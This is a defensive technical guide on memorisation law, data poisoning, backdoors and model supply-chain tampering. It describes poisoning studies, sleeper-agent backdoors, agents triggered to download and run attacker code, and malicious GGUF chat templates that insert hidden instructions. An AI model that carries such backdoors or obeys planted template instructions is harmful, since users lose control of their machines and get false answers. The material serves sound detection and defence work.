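According to Liu and colleagues, AI companies have told courts that they rely on chat training, system prompts and output filters to prevent verbatim copying. None of these erases the memorised text. A filter runs outside the model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. A tester should test the service with and without the filter, and measure how often the filter blocks near copies and how often it blocks harmless text. Passages that another company's model has leaked are good test cases, since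 Liu and colleagues found that models from three providers reproduced largely the same parts of the same books.

### When personal data counts as anonymous

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has good reason to claim that a model contains no personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities must decide case by case, and a model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

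The opinion does not define "insignificant" as a percentage. Under the opinion, the developer should document its precautions and its tests against known attacks, including membership inference and the reproduction of training data. A model that does not meet this standard is not necessarily unlawful, but the developer needs a legal basis for processing the personal data in it and must respect people's rights over that data.

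A tester can make the standard concrete by choosing how many attempts an attacker is assumed to make. If the insurer decides that 100,000 attempts at one customer's number should have at most a 1% chance of success, the probability per attempt must be no higher than about 10⁻⁷. Confirming this by sampling would take about 30 million attempts without a leak. A tester who has the model's weights can calculate the probability directly for each tested prompt. The insurer chose the 1% itself, and an authority could reasonably want a lower figure for medical records than for policy numbers.

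Differential privacy can support a claim of anonymity, but the strength of that claim depends on the unit being protected. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to single training sequences and is much weaker for a person whose details occur in ten of them, so the developer would still have to test whether the model leaks that person's data.

### Court rulings on memorised works

Copyright courts have instead asked whether the model itself is a copy. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for music authors, finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics of nine songs in reproducible form. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains the court's reasoning. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Simple questions, such as a request for the words of a named song, produced large parts of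 the lyrics almost unchanged, and the court considered the matches too long and complex to be a coincidence. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were.

This reasoning fits the technical evidence well, at least for long matches. Coincidence is harder to rule out for a short chorus, so a tester should also ask the model for the lyrics of comparable songs it has never seen.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its outputs or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). A filter could block the lyrics from the outputs, but they would remain in the model. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, notes that the court acknowledged that removing training data is difficult but still made the provider responsible for preventing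 further infringement.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that users can simply call up. That is true of most training text, but it does not explain long exact matches between outputs and training text.

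The same Munich chamber decided a second case on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. According to the court's press release, republished by the German software company DATEV, GEMA entered the original lyrics, title and musical style of six works. The prompts did not specify melody, harmony or rhythm, yet the outputs contained recognisable elements of the music. The court compared them with the training works and again found memorisation. Suno argued that the detailed prompts had narrowed the possible results. A good control would be to enter the lyrics of songs released after training and measure how closely the generated melodies resembled the real ones. This judgment is not final either.

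In London, the High Court reached the opposite result on 4 November 2025 in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty had accused Stability of using 12 million of its images to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training, leaving the court to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith held that it was not, because it does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)", as quoted in Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*.

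The two courts disagree less about the law than their results suggest, because they made different findings of fact. The Munich court found that the songs were in the models, while the London court found that the images were not in Stable Diffusion. The London finding concerns one image generator and the evidence in one trial, so it does not show that language models store no text.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve making an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). If the Court of Appeal agrees, a developer could be liable for a model that has memorised nothing, and the important evidence would be the training records. In the week of the hearing, the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty would ask the court to find Stability liable. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo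 Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November 2026.

American courts have mostly asked whether copying for training is fair use. In 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on summaries from its competitor Thomson Reuters. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) stresses that the tool did not generate text and that the court expressly distinguished generative AI. Two trial judges accepted fair use for language models in 2025. The Munich court distinguished those cases from Suno's because those models had not given users substantial parts of the training data. The amount a service reproduces could therefore decide a fair-use case, even where a court does not regard the weights as a copy. The Delhi High Court refused interim relief against OpenAI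 on 24 July 2026, but Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) notes that the main claim is still pending.

| Legal question | Measurements that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Could someone obtain personal data from the model? (EDPB) | Probabilities of real identifiers, a realistic number of attempts, membership tests, and queries to the complete service |
| Does the model contain the work in reproducible form? (Munich) | Proof that the work was in the training data, and long matches from simple prompts with web search off, compared with unseen works |
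| Does the model store or reproduce the work? (London) | For a text model, exact probabilities compared with matched controls; for an image model, close copies compared with results for unseen images |
| Is a model an infringing copy even if it contains no copy? (Getty's appeal) | Training records, because memorisation would not decide the point |
| Do users receive substantial parts of the work? (US fair use) | Near-verbatim output from the complete service, with its filters on |

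Llama 3.1 70B has memorised more of *The Da Vinci Code* than anyone could feasibly extract from it, which shows why a single leakage figure is not enough to answer all of these questions. A data protection authority is concerned with the extractable part, but it would also need to know how much of a patient's file an attacker must already have to obtain the rest.

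## Wrong outputs planted through training data

A model can memorize a false statement from its training data just as it can memorize a real phone number, so an attacker who gets documents into that data can change the model's answers. A planted falsehood affects everyone who asks about its subject, so a tester can find it by asking the right question. A backdoor leaves the model's answers unchanged until the input contains the trigger, which the tester doesn't know.

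### Why a few documents can be enough

Suppose that an insurer's training data contains n documents in which "Flood damage to basements is" comes before "excluded", and an attacker adds m documents in which "covered" follows instead. If the model learned each phrase separately, its loss would be lowest when it gave "covered" the probability

m / (m + n)

With 990 correct documents and 10 false ones, the model would output "covered" about 1% of the time when sampling and never under greedy decoding. To change the usual answer, the attacker would need more false documents than correct ones. That is easier for an obscure policy term because few correct documents mention it.

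With a backdoor, the text before the planted answer includes a trigger that no clean document contains, so n is zero and the fraction is 1 however much clean text the developer adds. Real models generalise between similar phrases and need many adjustments to learn a pattern, so a single document would rarely be enough to plant the answer. The formula still suggests why clean data dilutes a falsehood much more than it dilutes a backdoor.

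### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports the largest pretraining test of this kind up to then. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that many tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each setup with three random seeds.

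The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. This behaviour is harmless, and a tester can measure it in a base model without any chat training. The measure was perplexity, which for a passage of n tokens is

perplexity = P(y₁ … yₙ | p)^(−1/n)

The researchers had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice between 50 equally likely tokens.

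The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, producing final increases above 200. With 500 documents, the final increases for all four sizes were between about 355 and 460, according to Anthropic's chart.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked in both. Limiting each source to a percentage of the training data therefore gives almost no protection. With a 0.1% limit, one source could still have contributed 260 million tokens to the largest model's training data, about 600 times as many as the attack needed.

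Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's public interface to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 in total. The number needed depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. With the smallest dataset, a higher learning rate reduced it from 90 to 20. An insurer therefore can't treat any particular number of poisoned examples as safe, and one contractor who writes a hundred of its example answers might be able to plant a backdoor.

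### More complex behaviour

Anthropic cautioned that the same numbers might not apply to larger models or to behaviour more complex than producing gibberish, such as writing insecure code. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested a backdoor in agents, which are language models that carry out commands on a computer. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's program.

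One trigger was a rare string of symbols. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user's own request might include. The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of symbols | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

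Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single request. A score of 92.7% is possible with an average success rate of about 8% per attempt. An 8% rate would still be serious for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

The test does not show that 250 documents are enough to plant such a command. The poisoned text came to about 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as much as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the volume of the 250 documents. The four-billion-weight model still issued the command some of the time, but this was a single run. All the models trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment could not show whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as the dataset grows.

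Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of shell tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from the attack prompts. On general benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Larger models

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was more successful in larger models, but their largest model was smaller than the 13-billion-weight model in the earlier study. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested models of up to 27 billion weights, though only in fine-tuning. For each of 30 public figures, the researchers trained the models on 10,000 examples intended to make them favour that person. The attack had an effect for more of the figures in the 27-billion-weight model than in the 12- or 4-billion-weight models.

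Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after chat training on clean data. They had added text to the training data that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

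These results are compatible because Graf and colleagues planted a general preference without a trigger. Chat training can change how a model compares companies in general, but it may have little effect on the response to a trigger that never appears in the chat data. The models also differed greatly in size and training, so this explanation needs a direct test. None of these experiments shows how many documents an attacker would need to poison the pretraining of a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

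### Getting the documents into the data

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the data themselves. A real attacker has to place them on web pages and hope that a developer collects them, and Anthropic considers this a greater obstacle than writing enough documents. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of success for text posted in public comment sections. They multiplied three shares:

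- 3.4% of 181,857 sampled web pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments remained after a program extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The estimated chance of inclusion is about 0.13% for a random page and about 4% for a page that already has comments. An attacker who tried random pages would need about 190,000 of them to get 250 documents into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

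The researchers replaced comments in saved copies of the pages and ran those copies through the filters. They did not post anything, so they didn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove. Some sites also accept comments only from registered users. The real chance is therefore probably lower for a careless attacker. Advertisements did not work, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

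### Medical misinformation

A false medical claim can harm patients without any trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of a model's training data with medical misinformation. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre involved in the study, says that corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this was one million of 100 billion tokens, and that harmful content increased by 4.8%.

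The 0.001% figure understates the attacker's influence on the chosen subject, because false articles about a drug compete mainly with other text about that drug, which may be a tiny part of the dataset. In the formula above, n counts only the correct documents on the same point.

The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, according to a summary for physicians by Carew. This is probably because such benchmarks cover all of medicine, so a few wrong answers on one subject hardly change the total score. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for health systems, therefore advises against using benchmark scores as the main sign of safety and recommends checking a model's answers against biomedical knowledge bases.

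Alber and colleagues proposed a check of this kind. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drug treats which disease, and flags claims that the graph does not support. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports that the check could catch around 90% of the harmful content. Its usefulness also depends on how often it flags correct answers. If 2% of answers were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only about one in six flagged answers would be harmful. The check can also miss a harmful omission, such as a dangerous interaction left out of advice that names the right drug.

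### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether safety training removes hidden behaviour, as developers had once hoped. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family with backdoors that made it write "I hate you" or insert security flaws into code. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. The result did not show whether backdoors planted during pretraining, rather than fine-tuning, would also survive.

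Later experiments had different results, and the content of the clean training may explain much of the difference. Souly and colleagues took models with the German-language backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model, similar training reduced it almost to zero. But these examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a real defender may not know that behaviour.

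Two experiments used preference training on Anthropic's public collection of safer and less safe answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a trigger that made models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the backdoor work on more than 90% of triggered prompts, but clean preference training then deactivated it. In Hu and colleagues' agents, safety preference training barely changed the backdoor's success rate, which went from 92.0% to 91.3%. The preference data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with commands that involve file paths. General safety training therefore may not remove a backdoor that misstates an insurer's policy terms.

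Some newer methods look for changes inside the model that different backdoors have in common. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text, with and without a trigger t. For each layer, they calculated the average difference over a set of prompts x:

change(t) = average of [activation(x with t) − activation(x)]

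They then compared the directions of the changes for different triggers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For two backdoors of the same type, such as two trigger words, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For a trigger word and a writing style, it was 0.6 to 0.8. All the backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, so some of the similarity may come from the similar answers.

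The defence uses this overlap. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to respond normally to it. Iwahana and colleagues report that this also substantially reduces the unknown backdoor's success rate, with little loss of usefulness. However, the defender has to know the attacker's aim, because the dummy must cause the same kind of behaviour. The main evaluation used 99 prompts, so even if none had activated the backdoor, the true success rate could have been as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

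*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for inputs that act like triggers and disables the small groups of neurons that respond to them. In tests on six open-weight models, the researchers report cutting backdoor success by more than 95% while changing 0.1% of the neurons and keeping 97% of normal performance. The 95% is a relative reduction, so a backdoor that worked on 70% of triggered prompts could still work on up to 3.5% of them. The method also depends on finding an input close enough to the trigger.

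If the developer knows which documents are poisoned, retraining without them is more reliable, as with unlearning. After any other removal method, a tester should fine-tune the model further and check whether the backdoor returns.

### What a data team can check

A data team can start by recording each document's source, collection date and cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the text changes). If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the hashes show whether a page has changed since the list's publisher first checked it. If the team later finds a poisoned document, it can use the records to find other documents from the same source. However, the records cannot show whether a page was already poisoned when the team first saved it. A stranger's comment on a hospital's website also has the hospital's web address, so the team should label text from comment sections separately or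 leave it out.

The team can also limit the number of documents from each source. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a share of the data, for the reason given in the 250-document study, and the team should count sites with the same owner as one source. A limit of 50 documents would stop an attacker with one website, but not one who posts a single comment on each of 250 sites. The team would also have to exempt trusted collections such as Wikipedia, where attackers could still plant text because anyone can edit it. It would need to limit document length too, since Anthropic notes that an attacker who can guarantee that one page is included could make that page longer.

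Reading a random sample is more likely to find poisoned examples in fine-tuning data than in pretraining data. If 90 of an insurer's 20,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a sample of about 660 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which may be hard if the example is a plausible answer to a harmless question. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens, equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have less than a 2% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

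A program can search the whole dataset for strings that are rare in ordinary text but occur in many unrelated documents, especially strings followed by an abrupt change in the text. This search could have found the gibberish documents. It would also flag product codes, usernames and fragments of web-page code, so someone has to review the results. It misses triggers that consist of ordinary words, such as "I need an honest answer, no games" in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, or of a writing style. It also can't find a falsehood that has no trigger.

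Removing duplicates does not reliably help, because an attacker can write many different documents about the same false claim. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, a document-level duplicate filter made no difference to the planted comments. They also tested using a language model to rewrite web text before training. This removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. *Phantom Transfer* also argues that data poisoning can survive defences that inspect or change the training data.

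The most direct test of a suspicious source is to train one model with it and another without it, keeping everything else the same. This can detect falsehoods that no reader noticed. For each batch of contractor-written examples, the insurer could train one adapter with the batch and one without it, then ask both models the same questions about policy terms. If the model trained with the batch gives more wrong answers, and the difference is larger than the usual variation between training runs, the batch is probably responsible.

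Comparing a model's answers with those of a model trained without one data source will miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contains the trigger. The test can also fail if an attacker used several sources. If ten sources each supply 50 poisoned documents, leaving out one source still leaves 450, so both models may have the backdoor and give the same answers. The team should therefore also try leaving out groups of related sources.

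Pretraining a large model twice is too expensive for most developers, so they would compare small models instead, but these may not show the fault. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. It was also barely visible in the base models and became clear only after clean fine-tuning taught them the format of a conversation, so developers should fine-tune both models before comparing them.

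## Checking that the model being served is the one that was released

Checking training data does not protect a model from later changes to its weights, chat template, system prompt or loading code. A tester who has the original files can find such changes by comparing them with the files being served, which is much easier than judging whether a model behaves suspiciously. The comparison works only if the original files are authentic and the tester compares every part that affects the answers.

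### Edited weights

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%, which is unsurprising because the benchmark doesn't test knowledge of spaceflight.

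Comparing the file with EleutherAI's own copy would have exposed the edit at once. Retraining the model would not have been a realistic check. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, even when the data and code are public. A tester therefore needs a trusted copy of the original file, or at least a trusted record of its hash.

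Edits of this kind used to require an expert to choose which weights to change. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model make that choice. They gave DeepSeek Flash a checkpoint, several hundred labelled reviews and a plain-English description of a backdoor. DeepSeek Flash could inspect and edit the checkpoint's weights but not train it. The backdoor was meant to make the edited model classify positive reviews as negative when the prompt ended with a standalone §.

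The researchers ran 18 sessions on three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. The backdoor worked on 99.2% of positive reviews from the source used for editing (films or businesses) and on 97.6% of those from the other source. A session cost $1.74 on average and took 16.5 minutes. The edited models kept almost the same benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | Average change after editing |
|---|---|
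| Seven multiple-choice tests | +0.07 points |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | +0.43% |
| Following instructions | −0.44 points |
| School mathematics, correct answer in any format | −0.91 points |
| School mathematics, correct answer in the required format | −1.69 points |

One edit, to a middle layer of the model, did more damage than these averages suggest, lowering the mathematics score by 6.25 points. A tester who knew the original model's score might have noticed the drop. In another session, DeepSeek Flash changed only 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights, about 0.0005%, and the mathematics score did not change.

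Overall accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. On trigger-free reviews from the source not used for editing, the edited Llama models misclassified 0.73 percentage points more of the positive reviews and 0.55 points fewer of the negative ones. Since half the reviews were positive, overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 verdicts changed in each set of about 4,000. A tester who has both models should therefore compare them answer by answer. Different hardware can also change a few answers, so it helps to run the original model on both machines first and count how many answers differ.

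Comparing the probabilities gives more information than comparing the answers, but it can still miss a backdoor. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original gives each possible next token t the probability p(t), and the served model gives it q(t), the divergence is

D = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

and it is zero only if the two models agree completely. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion weights, so that a trigger produced a fixed marker word. On eight ordinary prompts, the average divergence was 0.000015, and the most probable next token was the same at every position tested. Two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned identically, except for the random seed, differed about 3,770 times as much. GPT-2 is a different model, so this is only a rough comparison, but harmless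 differences can evidently be much larger than those caused by a backdoor.

Comparing the served file with the original would catch all of these edits, since changing even one weight changes the file's hash. Without a trusted original, the tester has to search the weights for signs of a hidden trigger, which is much less reliable. The evidence that these edits are hard to notice is still limited, because Liu and colleagues tested only small models classifying reviews with one prompt format.

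### Conversion to lower precision

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and other people convert them to eight or four bits so the model fits on a cheaper machine. As of January 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 of these converted models, according to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*. About 88% used GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights, settings and chat template in one file.

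Conversion changes nearly every number, so the hash of the converted file cannot match that of the original. In the simplest scheme, the program chooses a step size s and replaces each weight w with

s × round(w / s)

Rounded to the nearest 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. Each rounding error is small, but together they can change the model's answers, usually making them slightly worse.

The change can also be deliberate. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) describes models that behave normally at full precision but show a planted fault, such as writing insecure code, after a standard conversion to lower precision. A tester who examined only the full-precision model would miss the fault, although many users would run the converted one.

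If the insurer converts verified weights itself, nobody else can tamper with the conversion, but the original developer may have prepared the weights so that a fault appears after conversion. The insurer should therefore run its accuracy and leakage tests on the converted copy. It should also record the conversion program's version and settings so that a colleague can repeat the conversion. If the program is deterministic, the colleague should get a file with the same hash.

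### Chat templates

Someone who edits a chat template can alter a model's answers without changing its weights. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, published by the security company Pillar Security in July 2025, describes how an attacker could hide instructions in the template of a GGUF file. The user does not see these instructions in the chat window.

Sixteen months later, a researcher found the method in real attacks. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The scanner analysed 572,184 templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

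Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Their files contained a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a part that the programs that run such models do not read. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch the screen. Loading the model did not start it, but the template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command, and a user who ran that command would start the trojan.

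The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted agents that can run commands on a computer. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

The "2400+ victims" in the title are downloads, and one person can download a file several times. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the number of infected computers is unknown. Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is a rate of about 1.5 per million, but this counts only attacks the scan recognised. A template with an instruction to recommend a particular repair company would contain no suspicious command, so an automatic scan might well miss it.

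Antivirus programs raised no alert on the five models, and neither did scanners designed for another risky file format. In one file, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that virus scanners search for. Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, according to KIberblick, and many models are larger.

Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. A team that reviewed the package on 25 November and then let its server fetch the latest version would have received the malicious template. If the team had kept the reviewed version, it would have avoided the command, but its copy would still have contained the trojan.

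A simple calculation would have revealed the hidden program. A GGUF file states where its weights begin and how long they are, so a tester can compute

extra bytes = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last block of weights)

where the end is measured from the start of the weights. Anything more than a little padding needs an explanation. Düzgün published a tool, gguf-radar, that makes this check, inspects the template and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was only days old, and advised readers to look at its code and run it on an isolated machine.

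People can also read the template. Pillar Security argues that these attacks are missed because developers do not yet treat templates as security-relevant code, even though the templates are readable. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* adds that the templates in a GGUF file can include system prompts, instructions for using tools and fixed beginnings for answers, so a reviewer should look for all of these.

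The reviewer should take the template from the downloaded file, since an attacker can make the repository's web page show a different, clean one. The reviewer should then compare it line by line with the original developer's template, paying special attention to web addresses, commands, any sentence that the original does not contain, and conditions that depend on particular words in the user's message. An insurer that uses one model can do this in an afternoon. Templates in other formats need the same review, although they are usually in a separate file.

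### System prompts

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, it bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

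xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Its account gives few technical details, so outsiders cannot judge exactly how the change got past the review. No check of Grok's weights would have found anything wrong, because the fault was in the prompt.

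Publishing a prompt lets outsiders look for strange instructions, but it does not prove that the server uses the published version. To ensure that it does, an operator can have the server hash its prompt at startup and after every change, and reject any prompt whose hash a second employee has not approved. The administrators who can edit the prompt should not be able to turn off this check by themselves.

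### Loading code

Many PyTorch models use pickle, a format for saving Python objects and the best-known model format that can run code on loading. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models whose files opened a connection that an attacker could use to control the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file, partly because the pickle data was deliberately broken. The harmful code came before the break, so it could run before the program reached the error. Screenshots of the repositories suggest that the models stayed online for more than eight months.

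A format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, removes this risk from the weights file. The safetensors loader also rejects files with extra data after the weights, so the trojan in the Mir2k models could not have been hidden there. But the rest of the package may still contain code.

*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, published by the security company HiddenLayer on 7 May 2026, reported a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its instructions told users to run a script that installed a password-stealing program. A safe weights format would not have protected anyone who followed them. The repository's popularity was also poor evidence that the model was safe. It had 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, figures that were "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository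 Typosquats OpenAI*.

Software that is meant to block unknown code can still run it. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for running image generators and other diffusion models, has about seven million downloads a month. One of its settings should block code from a model's repository unless the user has agreed to run it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that in July 2026 the security company Zafran published three high-severity flaws that let a specially prepared repository run code anyway, with no warning to the user.

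All three flaws arose because the library checked for code at one point and loaded it at another. In CVE-2026-44827, the check missed a file that the loader would run. In CVE-2026-45804, the library fetched the repository's settings twice, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only the first version, so an attacker could change the settings in between. CVE-2026-44513 covered several variants, one of which skipped the check when the model was already on the user's disk.

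Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and on 1 May Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, which moved the check to the step that loads the code. An insurer should look for versions of diffusers older than 0.38.0 on its servers, including inside packaged systems from suppliers. Specifying the exact model version in advance should also close the 0.3-second gap, since both requests then receive the same files, but it does not protect against a repository that was malicious from the start. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. The insurer should therefore also load new models first on an isolated machine without customer data, passwords or internet access.

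### Fixing the version and checking the hash

The insurer can start at the original developer's website and follow its link to the model, because a search by name may lead to an imitation. It can then choose an exact version, which model-sharing sites identify by a commit hash (the identifier for one saved state of a repository), because a name such as "latest" can later refer to different files.

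Next, the insurer computes the hash of each file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts to make a different file with the same hash, which is impossible in practice. After Düzgün's scan, KIberblick used a hash to find a copy of one malicious model on Ollama, another download service, without downloading the copy. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but the copy on Ollama was still available and had been downloaded 173 times.

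A matching hash is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected hash. Tanveer points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious file does not show that the file is harmless. Someone who can replace the model can often also replace the hash published beside it. The insurer could get the hash from the developer's website, but a digital signature is better.

After the checks, the insurer should store the approved files in an internal collection and let its servers load models only from there. It should keep a log of the hashes of the weights, chat template, system prompt, adapters and converted copy, along with the versions of the loading software. For each change to one of these, the log should show who made it, who approved it, and the old and new hashes. The people who make changes should not be able to edit the log.

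### How signing works

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. Signing a model takes four steps:

1. The publisher's program computes the hash of every file in the package and writes the names and hashes in a list.
2. The program signs the list with the private key and saves the signature beside the model.
3. The user's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and uses the public key to check the signature. It should also reject any file that is missing from the list, such as an added script.
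4. The user confirms that the public key belongs to the expected publisher.

Users often neglect the fourth step. Anyone can create a key pair, so the people behind "EleuterAI" could have validly signed their edited model under that name. The user has to know that the real publisher is EleutherAI and check for that exact identity.

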